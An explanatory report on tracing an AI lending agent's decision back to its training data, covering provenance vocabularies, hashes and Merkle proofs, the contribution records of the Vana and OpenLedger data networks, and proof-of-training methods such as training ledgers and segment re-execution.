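# Tracing an AI agent's decision back to its training data through provenance and contribution records

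## What tracing a decision to its data means

Training-data attribution is the area of machine learning that studies which training examples shaped a model's behaviour. Data provenance, an older field that developed around databases, covers where data came from and who handled it. Both are relevant to decentralised data networks, where many parties contribute data under shared rules and a ledger that no single party controls records each contribution. Some network operators claim that these records let people trace an AI system's outputs or actions back to the data behind them.

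In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chen pool 1,000 records of past loans, with 500 from Ana, 300 from Ben and 200 from Chen. Each record describes a borrower and whether they repaid. A lender downloads an open-weight base model, a general language model whose developer has released its weights, and uses the records to train an adapter, a small set of added weights that specialises the model in judging loans. The lender then uses the adapted model in an agent, a program that lets the model open documents, call other software and take actions. When a baker applies for a loan, the agent reads the lender's policy and the baker's bank statement, then declines the application. What would it take to identify the data that led to the refusal?

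Much of the difficulty comes from what training does to a record. A model's weights are the numbers that turn its input into its output. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of the field by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), reports that Kimi K2, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. During training, a program feeds the model some examples, measures the error and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error would change with a small change in each weight. The program then shifts every weight slightly to lower the error and goes on to the next examples. Fine-tuning continues this process from existing weights, using specialised data. With an adapter, the base weights stay fixed and only the added weights change.

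By the end of training, all three contributors' records have changed the same weights, and nothing in a finished weight shows whose records changed it. *DebugLM* (2026), which proposes training models to report tags for their own sources, describes the explicit link to the data as lost once training has compressed the data into weights.

The loan records are also only part of what the refusal depends on. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the probability of an output y as P(y | x, E, M, T, θ), where x is the prompt, E is any external material, M is the model, T is its training data and θ is the weights produced by training. For the baker, E is the lending policy and the bank statement. T is the 1,000 loan records plus everything the base model's developer trained it on, which can be a great deal. FineWeb, one public web dataset, has as many as 15 trillion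 tokens (words or pieces of words). A developer who releases a model's weights is not obliged to release its training data. If the policy rules out anyone with a recent overdraft and the statement shows one, the agent might have refused the baker even without being trained on the loan records.

### The links in the chain

A trace from the loan records to a person who wants to understand the refusal has six links.

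| Link | In the loan case | What a record could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Ana, Ben and Chen submit their loan records | Who submitted what, when and on what terms |
| Dataset | The lender cleans and merges the records | The exact list of records and every change to them |
| Training run | The lender trains the adapter | Base model version, data list, settings, final weights |
| Output | The model produces an assessment of the baker | Prompt, documents supplied, model version, text |
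| Action | The agent declines the application | The decision and the software call that carried it out |
| Reader | The baker, a contributor, an engineer or an auditor examines the trace | What that person saw and in what form |

A trace needs to record a model's output and the agent's action separately. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and from the agent's action, and call the auditable chain from source data to the action and its effects "decision–action lineage". For example, an assessment of "moderate risk" leads to a refusal only because a person or a rule has set the threshold for refusal below that level.

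If an early link in the chain goes unrecorded, it is hard to recover later. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, make this point about synthetic speech, using a chain of source, generated item, manifest (the fixed list of items in a training set), run and behaviour. They imagine two histories that leave identical files. In one, a given source produced the training item. In the other, a different source produced the same item, and somebody later attached the first source's label. A method that works only from the files receives the same input in both cases, so its scores cannot identify the true source. In the loan case, Ben might have copied some of his 300 records from a fourth lender. If nobody wrote that down, no later analysis of the adapter will identify that lender.

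Chang and Zhu also audited a private pipeline that generates spoken Japanese notes for care workers handing over a shift. The later links in the chain held up well, since two training runs had used the same 182 listed rows and each set of saved outputs covered exactly the 39 items held back for testing. Earlier links had gaps because the records listed the generating models under general aliases instead of dated versions, individual clips were not labelled with the speech software that produced them, and one checking prompt had no version number. Even the intact part of the chain linked the runs only to a list of items and did not show which item had caused any particular behaviour.

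### Provenance, lineage and the PROV vocabulary

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, who held it and with what rights. Lineage is the record of what people and programs did to data or to a model, and of what they derived from what. Darapaneni and colleagues treat lineage as part of provenance, while Hohensinner and colleagues use provenance for origin and lineage for transformation. Separating the two is convenient for a long chain. The terms on which Ana shared her records belong to provenance, and the removal of duplicate rows and the training of the adapter belong to lineage.

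The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a car. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. Relations connect them: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity or *was derived from* another entity, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another. Ben's 300 records are an entity, the training run is an activity that used them and generated the adapter, and the lender is the agent responsible.

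PROV uses the words "agent" and "attribution" in ways that can mislead. An agent may be a person, a company or a piece of software, so the lender and its loan program both qualify. Attribution means ascribing a thing to whoever is responsible for it, whereas an attribution score in machine learning is an estimate of how much some data affected an output.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who thinks she has found an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She retrieves the provenance record and finds that the chart was made from figures grouped by region, that those figures came from a government dataset, and that a man named Derek carried out both steps for a chart company. For a chart, this record gives Betty most of what she needs, because she can take the same dataset, repeat the two short steps and see where the error came in. The baker can't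 do the same, because the step that matters most is a training run that the baker can't repeat, and reading a list of its inputs doesn't replace repeating it.

### What a ledger adds

According to the documentation of prov, a software library for writing PROV records, a provenance record is somebody's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts of the same thing can be equally valid PROV. Data networks add tools that make an account hard to alter afterwards.

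A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, reduces Ana's 500 records to 64 characters. Changing one digit in one record produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Ana makes a commitment by publishing the hash before training starts, so anyone who later obtains the file can check that it is the one she had then. A digital signature ties the hash to a key. Ana signs with a private key that only she should hold, and others use the matching public key to verify that the private key produced the signature.

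The ledger keeps the signed entries in order. Many data networks use a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, in which each block of entries contains the hash of the previous block. According to Yaga, Mell and colleagues in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a 2018 report from the US standards institute NIST, the central property of a blockchain is that, under normal operation, nobody can change a transaction once it is on the ledger. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, which the network's computers run when its conditions are met. Such a contract could divide every fee the lender pays among Ana, Ben and Chen in the ratio 50:30:20.

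These tools protect an entry once Ana has made it, but they don't check whether it was true when she made it. A loan record with an invented income can be hashed just like an accurate one. The 50:30:20 split is based on the number of records.

### Influence

W3C's *PROV-DM* distinguishes use from derivation. If an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the artist's activity involved the paint, though people would not normally regard the painting as derived from it. Derivation requires a chain of use and generation, but the chain is "not sufficient", because what was used must also have influenced the result. PROV leaves it to other means to determine whether it did.

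In machine learning, the influence of a piece of training data is how much an output would change if somebody removed that data or gave it more weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the adapted model estimates the baker's risk of default at 24 per cent and the lender refuses anyone above 20. The lender retrains the adapter without Ana's records and the estimate is 23. Leaving out only Chen's records gives 26, and leaving out only Ben's gives 15. Without Ben's 300 records, then, the lender would not have refused the baker. Ana supplied half the data, but her records raised the estimate by only one point, and removing them would not have changed the decision. Chen's records helped the baker by lowering the estimate two points.

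The contribution record shows none of this. If the lender retrains with a different base model, every entry for Ana, Ben and Chen stays the same, including the hash, but all four percentages may change. Influence depends on both the data and the training procedure, as well as on the other data in the pool. If Ben and Chen had lent to very similar borrowers, removing either set might change nothing, because the model could learn the same patterns from the other, and only removing both would lower the estimate.

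In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) built a case with an unusually full record of each training item. They generated 5,000 artificial prediction tasks, recorded the mechanisms that produced each one, trained a small model on the tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets. This let them compare the recorded mechanisms with the scores from several attribution methods, and compare both with the effects of removing tasks and retraining from scratch. They measured how well the model ranked cases using ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Removing the 5 per cent of tasks that their main method ranked highest lowered the model's average ROC-AUC by 0.013, while removing a random 5 per cent lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs.

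The scores had thus found tasks that mattered, though the effect was small. They agreed with the recorded mechanisms less than one might expect, at 0.55 to 0.62 on the same scale. The researchers had also planted a misleading shortcut in some tasks and studied the model's reliance on shortcuts. These tasks appeared at the top of the ranking from a rival method, TracIn, at 1.81 times their ordinary rate, compared with 1.60 times for the main method. Yet removing the shortcut tasks that TracIn ranked highest had less effect than removing those the main method ranked highest, so a ranking can agree better with the recorded history and still be worse at finding the data that influenced the behaviour.

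### Three meanings of "traceable"

When somebody calls the refusal traceable, they may mean that there is a record of what went into it: these 1,000 loan records, this base model, this policy and this bank statement. They may mean that there is an estimate of what made a difference, for instance that the risk figure would have been 15 per cent without Ben's data. Or they may mean that the baker can get an explanation to act on, such as that the agent counted a returned payment as a missed one and a letter from the bank would correct this.

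Existing tools mostly supply one of these without the others. *Traceprop* (2026), which tries to join records to estimates, notes that established tools for tracking machine-learning pipelines produce no attribution scores, and that the attribution tools it lists do not connect to lineage. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026), a proposal for logging AI systems' access to human-made content, also separates records from estimates. Methods for estimating influence need access to a model's internals, while the protocol records access to the content before it reaches the model.

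Unlike a record or an estimate, an explanation depends on its reader. Hohensinner and colleagues define explainability as an active process that produces reasons a human can understand, and distinguish it from interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a model's workings directly. A list of 1,000 influence scores may be exactly what the lender's engineer wants, but the baker couldn't use it.

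### Who wants a trace

The engineer is looking for faults. Some of Ben's records might contain errors, or somebody might have poisoned them by planting records meant to make the trained model misbehave. Hohensinner and colleagues expect provenance to help developers trace harmful output back to flawed sources, and to separate bias that a model took from its data from bias that its design or training introduced. The engineer would want an estimate to narrow down the suspect records, then lineage to find every other model trained on them.

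The baker wants to contest a decision, but the useful evidence may have little to do with Ana, Ben or Chen, since the agent could have opened an out-of-date policy or another customer's statement.

For rights holders, a record of what data went into a model can be enough. Darapaneni and colleagues recount *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In June 2025 the judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The piracy claim depended on the provenance of the company's copies, not on how much any one book had changed the model's output.

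Contributors want credit and often payment. Pang and colleagues see tracing as a basis for compensating the people who create data, and how much each contributor receives depends on whether payment follows a record or an estimate. Payment by count gives Ben 30 per cent of every fee. Payment by effect on the baker's refusal would give him most of the fee, and would raise the awkward question of what to pay Chen, whose records made the refusal less likely.

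## How data networks record contributions

A network needs a record of who submitted what before it can pay Ana, Ben and Chen, whether by count or by effect. Vana, a data network, publishes a detailed specification for moving a person's data from an online account to a developer. OpenLedger, which launched its main network in November 2025, claims that its records extend further, to the model's outputs, but its documentation gives much less detail about how this works.

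Suppose Ana keeps her 500 loan records with an online accounting service and contributes them through Vana.

### From an online account to a ledger entry

The main component in Vana's *Full Specification* is the personal server, a program on Ana's computer that holds her data and answers requests for it. Ana opens Vana's desktop app and logs in to the accounting service in a browser window inside the app. A small program called a data connector copies her records from that session, and the app passes them to the personal server. The server checks that the records have the fields its template requires, adds the time of collection and saves the file. It then encrypts a copy, uploads it to a storage service and requests an entry in Vana's data registry, which is a smart contract. If Ana hasn't chosen a storage service, the process stops after the server saves the file, and nothing is added to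 the registry.

None of these steps proves that the records came from the accounting service. Vana's protocol leaves connectors to individual apps, and the template check covers only the format. If Ana changed a few missed payments to completed ones before the file reached her server, the file would still pass the check. Her own server also sets the time of collection, so the only independent date is the ledger entry's.

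Ana's server sends signed requests to a gateway instead of writing to the blockchain directly. The gateway checks the signature, makes the new entry available at once and adds it to the chain shortly afterwards. According to Vana's *DP RPC*, this lets an app complete a round of permission, payment and reading in roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds. A single company, OpenDataLabs, runs the gateway, and the specification describes it as "not decentralised". The company can't forge Ana's signature without her private key, but it could delay her entry, giving it a later date on the chain than the date she submitted it, or refuse to pass it on. Vana plans to spread the gateway's role among several operators.

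The hash is the least settled part of the record. *Data Storage*, a page from Vana's now-withdrawn documentation, specified the file's web address and an optional identifier that changes when the file does, such as a last-modified date. The storage company supplies such a date, so nobody can recompute it from the file as they could a hash. Vana has since designed a dedicated field for a commitment to the data, but marks it "Not yet live". For now, the clearest place to find a hash of Ana's file is the proof that a validator produces if she joins a pool.

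### Validation and reward in a pool

Vana's pools are called DataDAOs, though Vana now prefers "Data Collectives". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose rules and votes run through smart contracts. Ana, Ben and Chen could set one up for loan data. Before the pool admits a file, it runs a "proof of contribution", a program that checks the file and gives it a score. Vana's *Proof of contribution* lists four things to check: whether the data is authentic, belongs to the contributor, is useful, and is new to the pool.

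Ana pays a small fee for this check, 0.01 of Vana's token in the example in Vana's *Data Validation*. A smart contract assigns her a validator, one of a group of computers with special processors. She sends the validator her decryption key and the address of the pool's checking program. The validator decrypts her file inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents the computer's operator cannot see. It runs the program there and signs an attestation containing Ana's account address, hashes of the file before and after encryption, the address of the checking program, a verdict and a score between 0 and 1. Most of the attestation stays off the ledger, which holds a reference to it and often the score.

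Anyone who trusts the hardware then has good evidence that a particular program examined a particular file. The usefulness of that evidence depends on the program, and each pool writes its own. Vana's *The First Open Protocol for AI Data Sovereignty* (2024) suggests that a financial pool might assess the accuracy and completeness of transactions, while a social media pool might assess engagement and account age. Scores from different pools therefore can't be compared. In Vana's sample attestation, a file scores 1.0 on each of the four checks but 0.85 overall, and a reader would need the pool's program to find out why.

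A program can easily catch a duplicate row or a repayment dated before its loan, but it can catch an invented income only by comparing it with something outside the file. Some pools use cryptographic proofs for this, including zkTLS, which lets a person prove that a website sent them certain data without revealing the rest of the session. Such a proof could show that Ana's accounting service sent her these records, but not that what she had typed into the service was true.

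Vana also recommends scoring data with a "model influence function", which measures how much new information a piece of data adds to a model. This is closer to the influence the lender's engineer wants to measure, but the pool calculates this score when it admits the file. The lender trains its adapter later, perhaps on a different base model, so Ben's records may matter much more or less to the adapter than they did in the pool's test.

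After validation, the pool's contract issues tokens to Ana according to her score. Under the 2024 design, a developer who wants access must buy some of the pool's tokens and burn (destroy) them, which should make the remaining tokens more valuable. Vana's *Data Access in Detail* describes a price for each permission that doesn't depend on how much data the developer processes. Vana's network takes 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent goes to the pool in the first version of the scheme and pays for buying and burning the pool's tokens in the second.

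Winn reported in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, an April 2025 article for MIT's news service, that users receive rewards in proportion to how much their data helped to train a model. Vana's documents describe a less direct mechanism. A contributor's tokens depend on the score at admission, and later payments depend on who holds the tokens. The tokens are interchangeable, so if Ben sells his, the buyer benefits from any later fee, even if the buyer never contributed a loan record.

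### Access by a trainer

The lender can also get the data directly from Ana. It registers as a developer and asks for her approval, and Ana signs a grant that names categories of data and an expiry date. When the lender sends a signed request, her personal server checks that the signature matches the grant, that the grant is still valid and that it covers the data requested. After the lender pays a fee, the server sends the records.

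Vana's older permission contract listed individual files, but its current one lists only categories. A grant for loan history therefore doesn't identify which version of Ana's file the lender received. Someone tracing the file would also need the data registry, which now stores versions and a record of paid reads, or the log on Ana's own server.

If Ana changes her mind, the gateway marks the grant as revoked and her server refuses further requests. According to the specification, the gateway doesn't currently write revocations to the permissions contract, although Vana says anyone can verify consent on the chain, including its revocation. An auditor who relied on that contract a year later could find a grant that looked valid and wrongly conclude that Ana had still been willing to share her records when the lender last asked for them.

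Once the lender has the records, its copy is, in Vana's words, "outside the grant and the access log". The ledger therefore doesn't show how many adapters the lender trains on the records, if any, whether it deletes some of them first, or whether it passes them to somebody else.

A pool's owner can keep closer control of the data if the developer sends a program to it. In Vana's procedure, the owner approves both a dataset and a particular computation. The developer pays in advance and submits a job on the chain, the job runs in a trusted execution environment, and the developer collects the results. If the lender trained its adapter this way, the ledger could connect the loan pool to the job that produced the adapter. However, Vana's *Confidential compute* lists jobs over pooled data from several sources as planned, so this part of the record is still mostly a design.

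Vana's September 2026 upgrade added a smaller version of the same idea. A developer can request an "operation", an answer computed from a person's data, and receive it with a record of its lineage but without the underlying data. For example, an app could get a user's average sleep for the week without seeing the figure for each night. This works well for a sum or an average, where the computation is short and anyone with the data can repeat it.

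The table shows where the different parts of Ana's contribution end up when the lender reads her data directly.

| Item | On Vana's ledger | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's file | Identifier, format and address of the encrypted copy | Encrypted copy in storage; readable copy on her computer |
| Validation, if she joins a pool | Reference to the attestation, often with the score | Full attestation, with hashes of the file |
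| Permission | The parties, categories of data and expiry date | Revocation, held by the gateway |
| Reading the data | Record of each paid read | Log on Ana's personal server |
| Training | No entry | The lender's own files, if it keeps any |

### Proving that one record belongs to a dataset

An ordinary hash covers a whole file. If the lender merges the 1,000 loan records and publishes one hash of the result, anyone checking whether a particular record is included needs the entire file, with every other borrower's details. A Merkle tree lets them check one record without seeing the others.

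To build the tree, a program hashes each record, which gives 1,000 hashes. It then joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 500. Repeating the step leaves 250, then 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. When a level has an odd number of hashes, the program can pair the last one with itself. The lender publishes only the final hash, which is the root.

Suppose Ben wants to prove that one of his records, number 612, is among the 1,000. He supplies the record and ten hashes, one from each round of pairing. The first is the hash of the neighbouring record, 611, the second is the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up the tree. The checker hashes record 612, hashes the result together with the first of Ben's ten hashes, and continues up the tree with the other nine. The final result should equal the published root, but it would differ if even one digit of the record had changed.

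A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so Ben's ten come to 320 bytes. A dataset of n records needs about log₂ n hashes, and log₂ 1,000 is 9.97. A million records would need 20, because each doubling of the dataset adds one more hash.

The proof shows that record 612 is in the list used to compute the root, but not that the lender trained on that list. Showing that the lender did so requires evidence from the training run.

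### OpenLedger's attribution pipeline

OpenLedger organises contributed data into Datanets, which are shared datasets for specialised subjects. According to 0xjacobzhao's *OpenLedger Research Report*, an outside account of the network, developers can fine-tune open-source language models on OpenLedger with LoRA, a common kind of adapter. This setup is close to the loan case. Ana, Ben and Chen would contribute to a Datanet on lending, and the lender would train its adapter through OpenLedger.

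OpenLedger's *Data Attribution Pipeline* then sets out five steps:

1. Contributors submit datasets, and the network attributes each one to its contributor on the chain.
2. The network measures each contribution by its effect on training and by the contributor's reputation.
3. The network calculates influence scores, and training logs record the contributions.
4. Contributors receive tokens in proportion to the effect of their data on the model's outputs.
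5. The network penalises contributions that it flags as biased, redundant or adversarial, by taking some of the contributor's stake, a deposit of tokens. Contributors with too many penalties also earn less in future.

The second step combines influence with reputation. If Ana and a newcomer submitted identical records, removing either copy would have the same effect on the adapter, but Ana's better reputation could earn her a higher score. This may be a sensible way to discourage bad data, but it means the score is no longer purely an estimate of influence.

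If Ben and Chen had lent to very similar borrowers, each set of records would look redundant beside the other. The pipeline has no rule for deciding whether the redundancy penalty should then take the deposit from Ben, from Chen, or from whoever submitted second. It also has no formula for the influence scores. Secondary accounts describe influence estimates for small models and text matching for large ones, but these methods measure different things.

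OpenLedger's *Proof of Attribution* calls the whole mechanism cryptographic and claims that it links contributions to a model's outputs. Cryptography can tie Ben's file to his account and prevent anyone from altering his score afterwards, but it can't ensure that the score is correct. If the estimate credits Ana with an effect that came from Ben's records, the ledger will preserve the error and the contract will pay Ana.

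OpenLedger's records are more reliable for data that a model retrieves while answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. OpenLedger's *RAG Attribution* describes a system that logs the retrieved items, pays their contributors a small reward each time and adds citations to the answer. The system can log these items exactly because the search returns them as separate documents, not blended together by training. For the baker's application, such a log could show that the agent had opened last year's lending policy by mistake.

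A model may ignore a document in its prompt, or it might have reached the same answer without it. OpenLedger pays more for data that the system retrieves more often, so the contributor of a general document that matches many searches could earn a lot even if the document changes few answers.

Other networks record fewer links. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI projects that use blockchains, describes Ocean as issuing "datatokens" for datasets, with smart contracts that let only authorised users reach the encrypted data. Ocean therefore covers the dataset and permission to use it. Numbers Protocol records metadata and ownership, which belong to the first link. The survey classes Ocean, Numbers Protocol and Vana as projects for preparing data, and also lists OpenLedger under training, running and selling models. That classification describes what OpenLedger offers, not whether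 its attribution works.

### Evidence of use in 2026

In October 2026 Vana reported 1.5 million users, over 20 million transactions, and more than 100 apps and Data Collectives. Winn had reported over a million users and more than 20 live pools in April 2025. A contest that Vana ran in the summer of 2026 involved 43 apps and 18,000 people who brought their own data over three weeks. The 18,000 figure is probably a better guide to how many people actively share data, although it covers a single event and also comes from Vana.

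There is little evidence from outside Vana. Quicknode's *VANA* (2026), a maintenance notice from a company that gives developers access to blockchains, shows that the company updated its Vana service in January. This means someone other than Vana was maintaining access to the chain, but the notice does not show how many people used it or for what. Vana's own totals do not count models trained on contributed data either. In the clearest example, from 2024, more than 140,000 users contributed their Reddit data for a model that would write Reddit posts, according to Winn.

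Vana's promotional website also describes the upgrade Vana completed in September 2026 as including a system that releases decryption keys only against a valid grant, but its technical documentation lists that system as "in progress".

There is even less evidence for OpenLedger. The Block's *Polychain-backed OpenLedger launches OPEN mainnet for AI data attribution and creator payments* (2025) confirms the launch on 18 November 2025 and an earlier investment of $8 million. It also relays the claim that the network can trace every AI output to its contributors, but reports no test of it. The network's token was then trading more than 80 per cent below its launch level, and CoinDesk listed it at about $0.096 in June 2026. The token's price is poor evidence for or against the claim, since people can trade it without anyone training a model. The claim that OpenLedger traces outputs to contributors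 in live use still rests on its own promotional statements.

### What an entry proves

In the best case, Ben signs a hash of his 300 records and the network puts it on the ledger on 1 March. Anyone with the file can later confirm that somebody holding Ben's private key committed to exactly these bytes by that date. This is useful if the lender claims that Ben altered his records after a dispute, or if Ben claims to have submitted a different file.

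The entry doesn't show that Ben collected the records himself. If he copied them from a fourth lender who had never used the network, his entry would still be the first, and the fourth lender would look like the copier if they joined a month later. The pool's uniqueness check wouldn't catch this, because it can compare Ben's file only with data the pool has already received. The entry also doesn't show that Ben is one person with one account, which is a problem for any network that pays by contribution.

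It also does not show that the records are accurate. Lui and colleagues point out that an unalterable ledger helps auditors but cannot by itself prevent poisoning. If Ben had planted 20 false defaults among his records, the ledger would have made it easier to trace them to his account afterwards, but it would not have kept them out of the adapter.

A validator's attestation can add evidence about the quality or origin of data, provided that it refers to the right file. Vana's documentation describes the risk of "proof substitution", in which a buyer receives a genuine attestation with a different set of data. Ben could have a clean file validated, then send the lender another one containing the false defaults. Vana plans to address this with separate fields for the hash of the data and the hash of the proof, and any future attestation must refer to the data hash. The lender could then hash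 the file it received and check whether the validator had examined that same file. It would still have to trust whoever signed the attestation, which could be a single company, a group of attesters or a trusted execution environment, depending on the type of data.

The largest gap in these records is the link between submitting data and changing a model. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, notes that tamper-resistant logs protect a file's history but do not establish that a contribution had any influence. He examined the documents of four urban-planning projects in which residents and other participants supplied prompts, ratings and interviews for AI systems. One project gathered 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations. The projects described participation mainly in narrative reports, which seldom linked a specific contribution to a change in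 the system.

Mushkani proposes a ledger that would record such links, with tests that anyone can rerun before and after each change. For the loan adapter, an entry would link Ben's 300 records to a new version of the adapter and to the results on a fixed set of loan applications before and after the update. If the lender had added only Ben's records, a change in the results would be fairly good evidence of their effect. If it had added Chen's in the same update, the test would measure only their combined effect. Mushkani gives evidence that existing projects lack these links, but hasn't yet shown that organisations would maintain them. To maintain them, the lender would have to report its training runs, and neither Ana's signature nor the ledger can force it to do that.

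### Erasing data from a permanent record

European law gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have their personal data erased, which conflicts with storing that data on a ledger nobody can alter. In draft guidelines of April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national data-protection authorities, advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles. Networks usually reply that they keep the data elsewhere and put only hashes or pointers on the chain.

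Vana keeps the loan records off its chain, but its documents give different accounts of what happens when Ana deletes them. According to the full specification, her personal server deletes the encrypted copy from storage, removes the local copy and adds a marker so that other servers treat the record as gone. Vana's *Storage & Encryption* states that the encrypted copy remains in storage. In both accounts, the registry entry and the history of Ana's grants remain. Even without the loan records, that history could show which lender she dealt with and when.

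If an encrypted copy can't be removed, destroying its key can have much the same effect, because nobody can then read the copy. Vana's design makes keys difficult to destroy. Ana's server derives her encryption keys from a signature that her wallet, the software holding her private key, makes on a fixed message. Deleting the keys from her computer isn't permanent, because she can recover them by signing the message again as long as she has the wallet.

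Storing only hashes also doesn't guarantee privacy. Anyone can guess a record, hash the guess and compare it with the stored hash, even though nobody can reverse the hash itself. Suppose a record contains a borrower's name, a loan in whole dollars up to 50,000 and whether they repaid. Someone who knows the name has 100,000 possibilities to try, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second.

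The standard remedy is a salt, a long random number that the program adds to the record before hashing it. Someone who doesn't have the salt can't feasibly guess the record from its hash. If Ana later deletes both the record and the salt, the hash on the ledger no longer reveals anything about the borrower, but nobody can use it to verify what Ana contributed either. A network therefore can't fully erase a borrower's record and still let people verify a trace back to it.

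The borrower may also have no way to start the process. Ana's records describe other people, but Vana lets only the user who holds the data, in this case Ana, delete it. A borrower who wanted their record removed from the loan pool would first have to find out that Ana had contributed it and persuade her to delete it. Because deletion on Vana doesn't remove the lender's copy, the borrower would then have to find the lender and ask what it had done with the adapter.

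## Proving which data a model was trained on

Suppose the lender publishes the Merkle root for the 1,000 loan records, then buys 400 more records from a debt collector and trains the adapter on all 1,400. Neither Ben's Merkle proof nor Vana's registry would reveal the extra records.

Proof of training is cryptographic or statistical evidence that particular weights came from a stated training run on stated data. The lender has to support two claims, that it used the 1,000 records and that it used nothing else. The second is usually harder to prove. A contributor who wants payment cares mostly about the first claim, but an engineer looking for the cause of a fault also needs the second, since the fault could come from the 400 hidden records.

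### A ledger of the training run

The approach that requires the least computation is to extend the ledger into training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training ledger made from ordinary hashes. If the lender trains in batches of 50 records, one pass over the 1,000 records takes 20 steps and three passes take 60.

Before the first step, the lender records the Merkle root of the list of record identifiers and a commitment to the adapter's starting weights. After each step it adds an entry with the step number, the 50 identifiers in the batch, the model's scores on a set of test loans and a commitment to the new weights. It then links the entry to the one before:

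hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

Here hₜ is the hash after step t, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If the lender later swaps one identifier in entry 17, h₁₇ and every hash after it, up to h₆₀, will change.

An auditor makes four checks:

1. The root recomputed from the identifiers matches the recorded root.
2. The chain recomputed from the first entry ends at the recorded final hash.
3. The starting weights and the finished adapter match their commitments.
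4. The recorded scores and data valuations agree with the entries.

If all four checks succeed and the final hash was public in advance, the auditor knows that nobody has altered the ledger since then. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks do not prove the training was done correctly. Every hash would still match if the lender trained on all 1,400 records, saved the weights at 60 points during training, and wrote entries that list only the permitted 1,000. The lender could even write the whole ledger after training, unless someone else had dated the entries as they appeared. The researchers leave that step, recording the result on a blockchain, to future work.

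The root also covers only identifiers. If "Ben-612" is just a name, the lender can change the record it refers to without changing the root. Using each record's hash as its identifier would fix this. The tests used a simple classifier and 12 training examples in each of three subject areas, so it is hard to estimate from them what resources the ledger would need for a language model.

Payment or access rules can also give a trainer a reason to make false entries. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) describes a system that delivers data in regular instalments and suspends customers who don't register the hash of a model trained on the latest one. A customer who has trained nothing can register the hash of any file instead. Registration uses about 177,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. At the paper's prices, that costs about $3.54 on Ethereum or 3.5 cents on a cheaper network that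 settles on it. Oda therefore calls the rule an incentive mechanism "rather than a proof of training". The registration is still useful in a dispute, because the customer has signed it and the data provider's contract can require the customer to produce the model behind the hash.

### Repeating part of the run

An auditor can get stronger evidence by repeating some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2021, called proof-of-learning. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals) and the data used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. The method works only if producing a false log takes at least as much computation as honest training. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers showed an attacker could construct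 a log that passed the check with less computation.

*SciCheck* adapts the method for scientists who check each other's models. The trainer first publishes a blueprint with the dataset, the model's design and the training settings. It divides the run into segments of 50 steps, and after each pass over the data it commits to that pass's checkpoints with a Merkle root. A random draw chooses which segments to check only after this commitment, using a number that didn't exist earlier, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. The trainer therefore can't predict which segments the verifier will check and behave honestly only in those.

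For each chosen segment, the verifier receives the starting weights w, the list of batches and the claimed final weights w′. It repeats the 50 steps, arrives at its own final weights ŵ and computes an error:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

The double bars mean distance. If the repeated segment moves the weights a distance of 10 and ends 0.2 away from the claimed result, the error is 0.02. If the trainer never ran the segment and submitted the same weights for both its start and end, the error is 1. The verifier rejects the run if any chosen segment has an error above a set tolerance.

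The protection this gives depends on what share of the segments is false. If that share is s and the verifier repeats k segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. When 5 per cent are false, 60 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the same 60 checks have about a 0.6 per cent chance. To raise that to 95 per cent, the verifier would need to repeat 9,500 of the 10,000 segments, which is nearly the whole run.

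A single segment can also contain a lot of data. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, one segment processed 50 batches of 128 examples, or 6,400 in total, more than six times the whole loan pool. They calculate that if only one segment had been tampered with, checking ten segments would catch it between 1.5 and 12 per cent of the time, depending on the length of the run.

The experiments covered 2,700 training runs on models with up to about 500,000 weights. The method rejected every run with corrupted training examples, even when only 10 per cent of the examples were corrupted, because the bad examples were spread through all the segments. But when the trainer skipped the last 10 per cent of training and invented the records, between 31 and 47 per cent of runs passed, roughly in line with the 35 per cent that the formula gives for ten checks. Using 29 checks would reduce the pass rate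 to about 5 per cent.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model once. Most of that time went to a full training run that the verifier carried out to learn what honest training looked like. The repeated segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

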